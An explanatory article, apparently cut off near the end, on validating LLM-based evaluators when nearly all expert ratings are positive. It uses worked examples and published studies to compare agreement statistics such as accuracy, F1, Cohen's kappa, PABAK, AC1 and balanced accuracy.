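# Validating an LLM-based evaluator when almost all expert ratings are positive

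## What is an automated evaluator, and how is it validated?

An automated evaluator uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, to grade the outputs of another AI system. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and wants to know what share of the answers a doctor would accept. Doctors don't have time to read thousands of answers a week, so the hospital can write grading instructions for a second language model, give it each question with the chatbot's answer, and collect the verdicts. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and they call the grading model a judge, an autorater or an autograder. The evaluator includes the model, the prompt and the rubric, which is the written list of criteria for a good output. Changing any of these may change the verdicts.

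Evaluators make mistakes, so careful developers test them before relying on them. Experts and the evaluator rate the same sample of outputs, and the developer compares the two sets of ratings. The comparison is informative when the sample contains a fair number of both good and bad outputs. It is less informative when nearly every expert rating is positive, because an evaluator can then match the experts on almost every output and still be unable to recognise a bad one.

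### What an evaluator receives and returns

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) divides a rating task into an output to rate, instructions for rating it, and a fixed set of permitted answers. The instructions often contain a rubric and a few worked examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical template, which gives the model a question and a response and tells it to act as an expert evaluator, reason step by step, and then give a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A variant adds a reference answer for factual tasks on which the evaluator's own knowledge may be unreliable.

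The verdict can be binary (pass or fail), ordinal (a score on a scale, such as 1 to 5) or pairwise (the better of two outputs, or a tie). A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, since an evaluator can be right to prefer a dangerous answer to a more dangerous one. As Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, however, head-to-head comparison inherently produces balanced labels, so it avoids the problem of lopsided ratings. The problem arises for evaluators that grade one output at a time.

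Developers often turn an ordinal score into a binary verdict by setting a threshold. AI Eval's *Trusting your judges*, the documentation of an evaluation module for the website software Drupal, explains that the module converts every score to a scale from 0 to 5 and counts anything at or above a chosen threshold as a pass. Raising the threshold rejects more good outputs as well as more bad ones, so an evaluator's error rates apply only to the threshold at which they were measured. They also apply only to the model and prompt used at the time, and the module marks a validation as out of date once the developer changes either.

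### Why developers use one in place of experts

Some outputs can be graded without a language model, for example by running tests on a program. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes these code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but notes that they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Medical advice, essays and feedback to students can be good in many ways, so human experts have traditionally graded them.

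Expert labelling is slow and expensive. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that language models gave on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Expert labels already existed for one model's feedback, but labelling feedback from five more models took an estimated 200 person-hours, and developers have new models to choose from every few weeks. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that an evaluator with a single rubric took over a thousand times less time and money than nonexpert human graders. It was at least as accurate as they were in several cases, though the human comparison was a small pilot. The researchers urge developers to validate their evaluators against domain experts before using them.

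### How developers validate an evaluator

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes a procedure close to common practice, using the example of an app that generates company mottos and colour palettes. Experts first agree on a rubric. They then review 30 to 50 samples, mark each PASS or FAIL, and write down their reasons. If three or more experts take part, the majority decides. The developer runs the evaluator on the same samples, reads the cases where it disagrees with the experts, revises the prompt, and then tests the evaluator on 15 to 20 new samples. The experts' combined ratings are the reference labels, which are treated as correct in the comparison. Guerdan and colleagues call these "gold labels".

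Many validation reports summarize the comparison as the share of outputs on which the evaluator and the experts agree. For instance, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, on patients' questions around surgery, reports 93.1% agreement with physicians. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) find in *Reliability without Validity* that practitioners still rely heavily on raw agreement. A single percentage combines the evaluator's ability to accept good outputs with its ability to reject bad ones, and the two need to be measured separately.

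To separate them, the developer sorts the outputs into a confusion table, which crosses the reference label with the evaluator's verdict. It has four cells:

| | Evaluator rejects | Evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is unacceptable** | detection | miss |
| **Output is acceptable** | false alarm | correct acceptance |

Two rates follow, one from each row. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the evaluator rejects:

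*d* = detections ÷ (detections + misses)

The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects:

*f* = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct acceptances)

A perfect evaluator has *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, while one that rejects half of all outputs at random has *d* = *f* = 0.5. An evaluator is discriminative when *d* is clearly greater than *f*. If the two are equal, it is as likely to reject a good output as a bad one, so its verdicts carry no information about quality.

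*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) shows the method working on a sample with plenty of failures. A merge conflict occurs when two programmers have changed the same code in incompatible ways. The researchers had 292 resolutions produced by existing software tools, each with a human label, and ran their evaluator on all of them. Humans had found 181 acceptable and 111 unacceptable. The evaluator rejected all 111 bad resolutions, so *d* was 100%, and it also rejected 64 of the 181 good ones, so *f* was about 35%. That is a strict evaluator, and the evidence for its strictness is solid, at least for the kinds of error that merge tools make. (Its actual job was to grade resolutions written by language models, whose errors may look different.)

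### The positive class is not always the good one

The paper on merge conflicts doesn't use the letters *d* and *f*. It reports a "recall" of 64.6%, the share of acceptable resolutions that the evaluator accepted. In the Chrome guide, "recall" means the share of bad outputs that the evaluator caught. Both uses fit the textbook definition, the share of the positive class that a test identifies, but the positive class is acceptable resolutions in the paper and bad outputs in the guide.

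Both conventions are valid, and papers differ in which they use. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct response as positive, as do Jain and colleagues and the Drupal module. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) codes an incorrect response as 1, so its "true positive rate" is the rate at which the evaluator flags bad outputs. Collot and colleagues also treat a policy violation as positive in one of their examples. A reader who assumes the wrong convention may take a high true positive rate to mean that an evaluator catches nearly every failure, when it only means that the evaluator approves nearly every good output. The table converts the usual terms.

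| Term in the paper | If "acceptable" is positive | If "unacceptable" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, sensitivity, recall | 1 − *f* | *d* |
| True negative rate, specificity | *d* | 1 − *f* |
| False positive rate | 1 − *d* | *f* |
| False negative rate | *f* | 1 − *d* |

### Two evaluators and 200 outputs

Suppose experts have rated 200 outputs of a system, 190 as acceptable and 10 as unacceptable, and assume for now that their ratings are correct. A developer tries two evaluators on these outputs.

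Evaluator A accepts everything.

| Evaluator A | Rejects | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptable outputs | 0 | 190 | 190 |

Its detection rate is 0 ÷ 10 = 0, and its false alarm rate is 0 ÷ 190 = 0.

Evaluator B rejects 6 of the 10 bad outputs and 10 of the 190 good ones.

| Evaluator B | Rejects | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
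| Acceptable outputs | 10 | 180 | 190 |

Its detection rate is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%, and its false alarm rate is 10 ÷ 190, or about 5.3%.

B is a mediocre evaluator, but it does distinguish good outputs from bad ones, since it is over eleven times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one. A is useless because it labels every output "acceptable". Lee and colleagues use the same extreme case to show how badly an evaluator can mislead. If it accepts every response, the system under test scores 100% whatever its true quality.

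Only the row of ten bad outputs distinguishes A's failure from a success. A smaller sample would contain very few bad outputs. At the same rate of one in twenty, the Chrome recipe's final test of 15 to 20 samples would contain about one.

### Why the labels become skewed

Class imbalance of this kind, with far more positive examples than negative ones, is common, and the simplest cause is that the system is good. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 7.5% of the feedback items were invalid. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, estimated the probability that a response would earn a high-quality rating (4 or above). This probability exceeded 0.9 for all five language models in each of 11 domains. The raters did give low marks to clinicians' answers, for which the probability fell below 0.5 in several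 domains and to 0.11 for avoiding the omission of critical information.

The choice of inputs also affects how many failures a validation sample contains. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with tasks that a system mostly fails, from regression tests, which check that it still does what it used to do and should have a pass rate near 100%. A developer who draws the validation sample from a regression suite, or from everyday requests, will find few failures in it. Harder inputs can produce more. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), clinicians rated roughly 2 to 7% of medical language models' answers unsafe in the first samples. The unsafe share rose to only 9.1% in a further sample that concentrated on cases with clinical details missing and on prompts that pushed the model to commit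 to an answer.

Other failures disappear before any expert sees them. Jain and colleagues generated a new output whenever a model failed to return one, and the Drupal module keeps empty replies out of its labelling pool. Both practices are sensible, but to a user an empty reply is a failure. In one of Afrasyab's samples, 21 of 90 responses were dropped during review because they were cut off or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate number of them were responses that two evaluators had both labelled unsafe.

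Finally, the skew can come from the raters and from the scale they use. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, four clinicians checked which medical specialty a language model had chosen for a given diagnosis. They rated 81.5% of the choices fully correct, and counting "partially correct" and "reasonable but suboptimal" choices as acceptable brought the total to 97.03%. One clinician found errors in 9.15% of cases while the others averaged 0.68%, so the number of negative examples depended a good deal on who was rating. Unlike the other causes, lenient rating leaves bad outputs in the set but labels them as good, so when an evaluator correctly rejects one, the rejection is counted as a false alarm.

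A developer cannot easily balance the set afterwards. Collot and colleagues note that nobody knows the labels while assembling the set, that rare behaviours are costly to collect, and that discarding good outputs to balance the set wastes expensive expert work.

### What a set without failures can measure

Each of the two rates is calculated from its own row of the confusion table. If a set has no negative examples, the top row is empty. The bottom row still gives the false alarm rate *f*, but the detection rate *d* can't be estimated because it is zero divided by zero. The Drupal module correctly records the missing rate as unknown rather than zero, and it doesn't label an evaluator "trusted" until the evaluator has scored at least 10 passes and 10 failures.

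*d* can be calculated from a handful of negative examples, but the estimate is imprecise. In Afrasyab's main validation sample of 120 answers, the evaluator flagged 44% as unsafe and the clinicians' majority only 6.7%, so most of the flags were false alarms. The sample had too few unsafe answers to measure detection, so Afrasyab assembled the harder sample. In that sample, the evaluator flagged all six answers that the clinicians' majority called unsafe, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 61% to 100%.

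If the test set contains no bad outputs, the comparison can even favour the wrong evaluator. Without its 10 bad outputs, the running example has 190 left, on which A makes no mistakes and B makes ten.

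## Why can agreement with experts look high when the evaluator is useless?

Agreement counts every output equally, so the more common label dominates the score. This is why, in the running example, evaluator A agrees with the experts more often than evaluator B, even though A accepts all 200 outputs and B catches six of the ten bad ones. A also scores higher than B on some of the other measures statisticians have proposed for lopsided labels.

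### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is raw agreement with the reference labels, which papers also call percent agreement or exact match. A is right on 190 of 200 outputs (95%), and B is right on 6 + 180 = 186 (93%).

If *q* is the share of unacceptable outputs in the test set, then

accuracy = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)

In the example *q* is 0.05, so the detection rate has 5% of the weight and the false alarm rate has 95%. To beat an evaluator that accepts everything, another evaluator must be more than (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one. Here that is 19 times, and B is only about 11 times as likely. If the same two evaluators were tested on a set with more than about 8% bad outputs, B would agree with the experts more often than A.

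The F1 score is popular in machine learning as a remedy for this. It combines recall with precision, the share of the evaluator's positive verdicts that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

With "acceptable" as the positive class, A has 190 true positives, 10 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 380 ÷ 390, or 0.97. B's is 360 ÷ 374, or 0.96. The F1 formula doesn't include correct rejections of bad outputs, which Collot and colleagues call a "fatal flaw" when both kinds of error matter.

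The ranking also depends on which label is treated as the positive class. With "unacceptable" as the positive class, A's F1 is 0 and B's is 12 ÷ 26, or 0.46. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, is 0.49 for A and 0.71 for B. It ranks them correctly here, but Collot and colleagues point out that both scores still depend on the class balance, because precision does.

### Cohen's kappa, step by step

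Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to discount the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The formula is

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) ÷ (1 − *P*e)

where *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the expected agreement. To find *P*e, one supposes that the evaluator rejects as many outputs as it really did, but picks them without regard to their quality. For B the calculation runs as follows.

1. The experts accept 190 of 200 outputs (0.95) and reject 10 (0.05).
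2. B accepts 184 (0.92) and rejects 16 (0.08).
3. By chance, both would accept 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874 of the outputs, and both would reject 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. So *P*e = 0.878.
4. The observed agreement *P*o is 0.93.
5. κ = (0.93 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878) = 0.052 ÷ 0.122 ≈ 0.43.

Evaluator A accepts everything, so its expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Its observed agreement is also 0.95, so κ = (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0.

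Kappa is zero for any evaluator that doesn't discriminate. With two classes, its numerator, *P*o − *P*e, equals 2*q*(1 − *q*)(*d* − *f*), which is zero when *d* equals *f*, however high the agreement.

This is an advantage over accuracy, and some researchers choose kappa for this reason. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users showing signs of psychosis, reports kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa handles class imbalance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) applied kappa to three evaluator models that had annotated the same material and found an average of only 0.118. In one category the evaluators agreed on a high percentage of items, but the low kappa showed that this agreement was due to the imbalance of the data.

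### The kappa paradox

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) in the numerator also makes kappa fall as bad outputs become rarer, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. This is kappa's best-known problem. B has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5.3%. At those rates, its kappa would be 0.55 on a set that was half bad. It is 0.43 on the actual set and would be about 0.16 on a set with 1% bad outputs.

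Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990 as "high agreement but low kappa", and it became known as the kappa paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with two pairs of raters, where each pair agrees on 85 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair with balanced ratings and 0.32 for the pair who mostly answer "yes".

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a veterinary example with real data. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), yet kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", and kept the seven disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

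A kappa value therefore depends partly on the test set, so values from different sets aren't comparable. When Norman and colleagues ran 21 evaluators on three benchmarks, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench and 10.2 on RewardBench. KR-20, a reliability statistic from educational testing, has the same problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which KR-20 is 0.52. A reader might take that for the judge's reliability, but a scorer that made no errors would have produced the same value on those responses.

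Still, a low kappa on skewed data often reflects a real weakness, so calling it a "paradox" can be too generous. In the eye examinations, the two veterinary examiners agreed on only one unfit dog. Kowalska and colleagues report that negative agreement, which measures consistency on the "no" ratings alone, was 22%, compared with 94% for the "yes" ratings.

Skew by itself does not force kappa down either. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) gives an example in which two annotators looked for scientific claims among 667 sentences. One marked five sentences, the other marked six, and four were the same. This set is far more skewed than the dogs' eyes, but kappa was 0.72 because the annotators had largely found the same rare items.

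### PABAK and AC1

Researchers who regard low kappas on skewed data as misleading often turn to one of two alternatives. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, dates from 1993. It fixes the expected agreement at 0.5, and the formula then reduces to

PABAK = 2*P*o − 1

A's PABAK is 0.90 and B's is 0.86. Since PABAK is accuracy on a different scale, it ranks evaluators exactly as accuracy does. The usual justification for PABAK assumes that two raters' agreement would stay the same if the classes were balanced, in which case PABAK equals the kappa they would have had. For the veterinary examiners it gives 0.77, the same as the rearranged data. On a balanced set, however, A's agreement would drop from 95% to 50%, and its PABAK from 0.90 to 0.

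The other alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced at the start of the 2000s. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance:

*P*e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. For A, π = (0.95 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.975, so *P*e ≈ 0.049 and AC1 = (0.95 − 0.049) ÷ (1 − 0.049) ≈ 0.95. For B, π = 0.935, *P*e ≈ 0.122 and AC1 ≈ 0.92. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, this chance term cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's approaches 1 on very skewed data.

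The case for AC1 rests on examples like one from Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, in which two raters each classify 90% of positive items and 90% of negative items correctly. They agree on 82% of items whatever the proportion of positives. When the classes are balanced, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. When positives make up 5% of the items, kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.76. At 1%, kappa is 0.07 and AC1 is 0.78. Gwet finds it absurd that two good raters should get such a low kappa merely because one class is rare.

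That complaint is fair when the raters are already known to be good, but in validation we don't yet know whether the evaluator is. Gwet's derivation assumes that raters guess at random on some items and are certain about the rest, and that lopsided ratings mean they rarely guessed. A's ratings are lopsided because it accepts everything, so AC1 is calculated as if A were certain.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show that AC1 can be close to 1 when two raters' decisions have no association, as with A and the experts. It can be high even when the raters disagree as much as possible. Suppose two raters each rate 90% of items positive and never rate the same item negative. They agree on 80% of items, the minimum possible at those rates, and AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also object to interpreting AC1 with the verbal scale that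 Landis and Koch devised for kappa, which would put A's agreement with the experts in the top category, "almost perfect".

The full set of results for the two evaluators, including two statistics that the discussion comes to below, is as follows.

| Statistic | A (accepts everything) | B (detects 60%) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% | A |
| F1, "acceptable" as positive | 0.97 | 0.96 | A |
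| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.86 | A |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | A |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.77 | B |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.55 | B |

A high PABAK or AC1 is good evidence that two raters seldom disagree. But when 95% of outputs are acceptable, an evaluator that accepts everything will seldom disagree with the experts, so a high value on either statistic is not evidence that the evaluator detects bad outputs.

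Recent work on language models uses both. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares human and model judgements of search results, uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa "collapses under class imbalance". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. All three could be high for an evaluator like A on such skewed sets.

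*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 more safely. It studies models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. It also uses AC1 instead of kappa, but it separately reports "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant papers that a model wrongly excluded. These errors matter most in a review, since a later stage usually catches papers included by mistake. Two models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how many relevant papers they lose.

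### When nearly every label is "correct"

A large study of AI agents in science shows that these statistics can differ widely on real expert ratings. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to annotate records of agents at work. The model labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and marked the links between them. To validate the annotations, three domain experts independently reviewed a sample of 25 records and judged nearly all of the annotations correct.

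The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their overall kappa was only 0.067. The researchers attributed the low kappa to almost all ratings being "correct" and reported a PABAK of 0.853 as the more informative measure. They concluded that disagreements were rare, which PABAK can support.

On the labelled steps, one pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 items, with a PABAK of 0.976 and a kappa of −0.006. They disagreed on about five items, and with so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if both experts marked some steps as wrong but never the same step. The annotators who looked for claims among 667 sentences had a barely higher PABAK, 0.99, even though they agreed on most of the rare items. The sample doesn't show whether the experts missed each other's errors or had different ideas of what an error was.

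Ríos-García and colleagues report only a percentage, 95.7%, for agreement between the experts and the model. They note that this exceeds the 92.6% agreement among the experts and conclude that the model's annotations are comparable in quality to human ones. The percentage shows that the experts seldom objected to an annotation, but if experts don't find the same errors, their approval is weak evidence that the annotations contain few errors.

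### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that developers should choose evaluators by a different statistic. They start from the evaluator's usual job, which is to compare systems by how often each produces bad outputs. A suitable statistic should reflect performance on both classes, and it should stay the same when the class balance of the test set changes or when someone swaps the labels "positive" and "negative".

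Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950, meets these conditions. In the terms used here it is simply

*J* = *d* − *f*

It is 0 for A and 0.60 − 0.053 ≈ 0.55 for B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the evaluator's accuracy on bad outputs and its accuracy on good ones:

balanced accuracy = (*d* + 1 − *f*) ÷ 2 = (*J* + 1) ÷ 2

For A this is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.50, and for B it is (0.60 + 0.947) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.77. The two statistics always rank evaluators in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for reports because its scale resembles that of ordinary accuracy, but an evaluator that cannot discriminate scores 0.50.

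*J* has a practical meaning that the agreement statistics lack. Suppose a share *x* of a system's outputs is truly bad. The evaluator will reject a share

*y* = *d* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*)

If a second system's true share of bad outputs is higher by Δ*x*, the share that the evaluator rejects is higher by (*d* − *f*) × Δ*x*, or *J* × Δ*x*. So *J* is the fraction of a real difference between two systems that appears in their rejection rates. If one system has 5% bad outputs and another has 15%, B would reject 8.0% of the first system's outputs and 13.5% of the second's, shrinking a gap of 10 percentage points to about 5.5. A would reject none from either, so both systems would appear to have no bad outputs.

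Kappa was designed to measure consistency between two fallible raters. Collot and colleagues consider it the wrong measure when the true labels are known, because a correction for chance is then irrelevant. Their argument depends on the reference labels being right, which the experience of Ríos-García and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with a set of 1,000 outputs from a safety evaluation, of which 8.3% violated a policy. They had two candidate evaluators:

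| | Stricter evaluator | More lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *d* | 76% | 57% |
| False alarm rate *f* | 15% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's *J* | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The lenient evaluator has higher accuracy and macro-F1 than the stricter one, even though it misses 36 of the 83 violations and the stricter one misses 20. The stricter evaluator has higher balanced accuracy.

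They also simulated 100,000 cases, each with three evaluators with random error rates and five systems whose true rates of bad outputs lay between 1% and 50%. The best evaluator was the one that ranked the five systems most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy on a labelled test set picked that evaluator 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The average loss in ranking accuracy from a wrong choice was also smaller with balanced accuracy (0.033) than with plain accuracy (0.067). From the balanced test set to the one with the fewest bad outputs, the loss from using plain accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy grew only slightly.

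The direction of these results follows from the algebra, but their size depends on how the simulation was set up. The simulation drew *d* and *f* independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half of the candidate evaluators were worse than chance. That is unlikely to be true of the evaluators a developer would seriously consider. It also gave each evaluator the same error rates on all five systems. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators may violate this assumption, for example by favouring outputs from related models.

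### Where balanced accuracy falls short

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, even though one kind of error may be far more serious than the other. In the example with 83 violations, the stricter evaluator caught 16 more of them than the lenient one and raised 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra detection. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm only means that someone rereads an output, but it may not be if the evaluator automatically blocks whatever it rejects. Balanced accuracy would have favoured the stricter evaluator at up to 11 false alarms per extra detection, because the set contained 11 times as many good outputs as bad ones. In the running example the limit would be 19. These limits depend on the makeup of the test set, not on how serious each error is. Plain accuracy counts one false alarm as equal to one missed violation, which is rarely appropriate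 when the failures are dangerous. Collot and colleagues advise developers to look at the confusion table and both error rates alongside the summary figure.

Even for comparing systems, a higher *J* isn't always better, because false alarms add noise. Another example from Collot and colleagues compares an evaluator with *d* = 25% and *f* = 2.5% to one with *d* = 20% and no false alarms. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 0.61 to 0.60. But suppose the developer wants to tell a system with 5% bad outputs from one with 15%. The second evaluator measures a slightly smaller gap, 2 points instead of 2.25, but with much less noise. The first would need about 1.8 times as many outputs to establish the difference with the same confidence.

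The most serious limitation for a developer with nearly all-positive labels is the small number of bad outputs. If they are a random sample of the system's failures, the estimate of balanced accuracy is unbiased, or right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. B's detection rate rests on ten outputs, so each one moves it by 10 points and moves balanced accuracy by 5. If B's true detection rate is 60%, a fresh sample of ten bad outputs would give between four and eight detections about nine times in ten, which puts balanced accuracy between 0.67 and 0.87. A confidence interval for *d* shows this uncertainty, which can't be seen from the balanced accuracy figure alone. The 190 good outputs contribute very little to the error, so labelling another thousand would hardly help.

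If a set has no bad outputs, balanced accuracy and *J* are undefined, but A would get a perfect score on accuracy, F1, PABAK and AC1.

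## How often do LLM evaluators accept bad outputs?

Several studies have measured how often LLM evaluators accept bad outputs, using mistakes that AI systems made on their own rather than planted errors. The evaluators detected between 0% and 99% of these mistakes, depending on the model, the task and the evaluator's design.

### Feedback on students' programs

The study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to the case of a developer whose expert ratings are nearly all positive. It used 366 student programs from 69 assignments. For each program, a model wrote a corrected version and comments for the student on particular lines. Experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six models and found 453 invalid, of which 362 made a wrong suggestion and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

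Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then served as evaluators. The prompt included a worked example and instructions to list the student's mistakes, compare the two versions of the program, and label every comment valid or invalid with a short justification.

Most of the evaluators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but their detection rates were typically below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid comments, 83.8%. Its Youden's *J* is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for an evaluator with *d* = 25% and *f* = 4%. It was therefore considerably better at telling good comments from bad, even though its raw agreement with the experts would be lower (about 81.5% against 91%).

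Combining the evaluators had limited benefit because they tended to miss the same invalid comments. Only 2% of these comments were caught by all fourteen evaluators, and more than a quarter were caught by none (the paper gives both 26% and 29%). A majority vote had a detection rate of 19.2%. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen evaluators reject it. This raised the detection rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. The largest error in estimating a system's share of valid comments fell from 4.8 percentage points under majority voting to 2.8. They needed the expert labels to find the best threshold, so it may differ for another task.

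Their second remedy is a regression that corrects the totals but not the individual verdicts. It estimates the systems' success rates and the evaluators' error rates by finding the values that best reproduce the observed acceptance rates, with expert labels for some systems to constrain the estimates. The largest error was 15.8 points with no labelled systems, matched that of the best voting method with one, and fell to 1.2 points with five, although using five left only one labelled system for each test. The method assumes that an evaluator makes errors at the same rate on every system, as does the correction formula discussed later under uncertain error rates. It also can't show which comments are wrong, so it would not keep any of them from reaching a student.

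### Clinical answers, with the correct diagnosis supplied

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave its evaluators more help. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Two physicians and two senior interns scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including the precision of the diagnosis, the quality of the reasoning about alternatives, and clarity. Scores of 0.25 or lower counted as failures, which gave a set of 142.

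Each evaluator received the full case, the rubric, the answer and the correct diagnosis. The researchers counted a score of 0.75 or higher as approval. Two evaluators returned a few unusable scores, so their totals are slightly smaller.

| Evaluator | Failures scored | Failures approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
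| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

The paper calls these outputs "clinically incorrect", which is a little too strong. An answer failed if it scored low on any of the seven dimensions, so some may have reached the right diagnosis by poor reasoning. The breakdown by dimension is more informative than the totals. GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the answers with poor reasoning about alternatives. This is probably because an evaluator can check a diagnosis against the correct one, but the correct diagnosis doesn't help much in deciding whether an answer considered the right alternatives. Llama usually failed even at the simple comparison, approving 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

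The tendency to accept bad outputs is common among LLM evaluators but not universal. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, found that on questions with an official answer, its evaluator was more likely to reject a good answer than to accept a bad one. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and correctly rejected 27.1%, so it caught about 97% of the bad ones. It also rejected 15% of the answers that humans considered correct, sometimes because they were accurate but short on detail.

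### Defects that the evaluator noted but did not report

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent was in production, but the conversations came from a simulator that favoured difficult situations, such as cancellations and complicated dietary needs. Human reviewers read the full transcripts, looking for faults such as an item in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered, or an order that the agent failed to place after the customer confirmed it.

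The automated quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewers found in the first batch (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a larger set of 100 conversations, which included the first batch, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate flagged none of the conversations.

The evaluator model appears to have been able to recognise the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it logged a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The rubric covered only customer intent, brand voice and personalization, and the model filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate didn't use the rubric scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or violated a fixed rule.

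The zero therefore reflects the model, rubric and gate together, rather than what the model could detect. It isn't clear how good the model was, because Zhang and colleagues did not check how many of its notes were right. A developer who tested the model alone would have missed the problem, and looking only at the gate's verdicts would have led to the wrong diagnosis.

### Newer models detect more

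Many of the evaluators above are now out of date. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models as evaluators of recorded runs by AI agents using computers and phones. Of the 1,019 runs, 57% failed. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The evaluators received the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. A "hard" subset of 284 runs consists mostly of those on which the annotators had disagreed.

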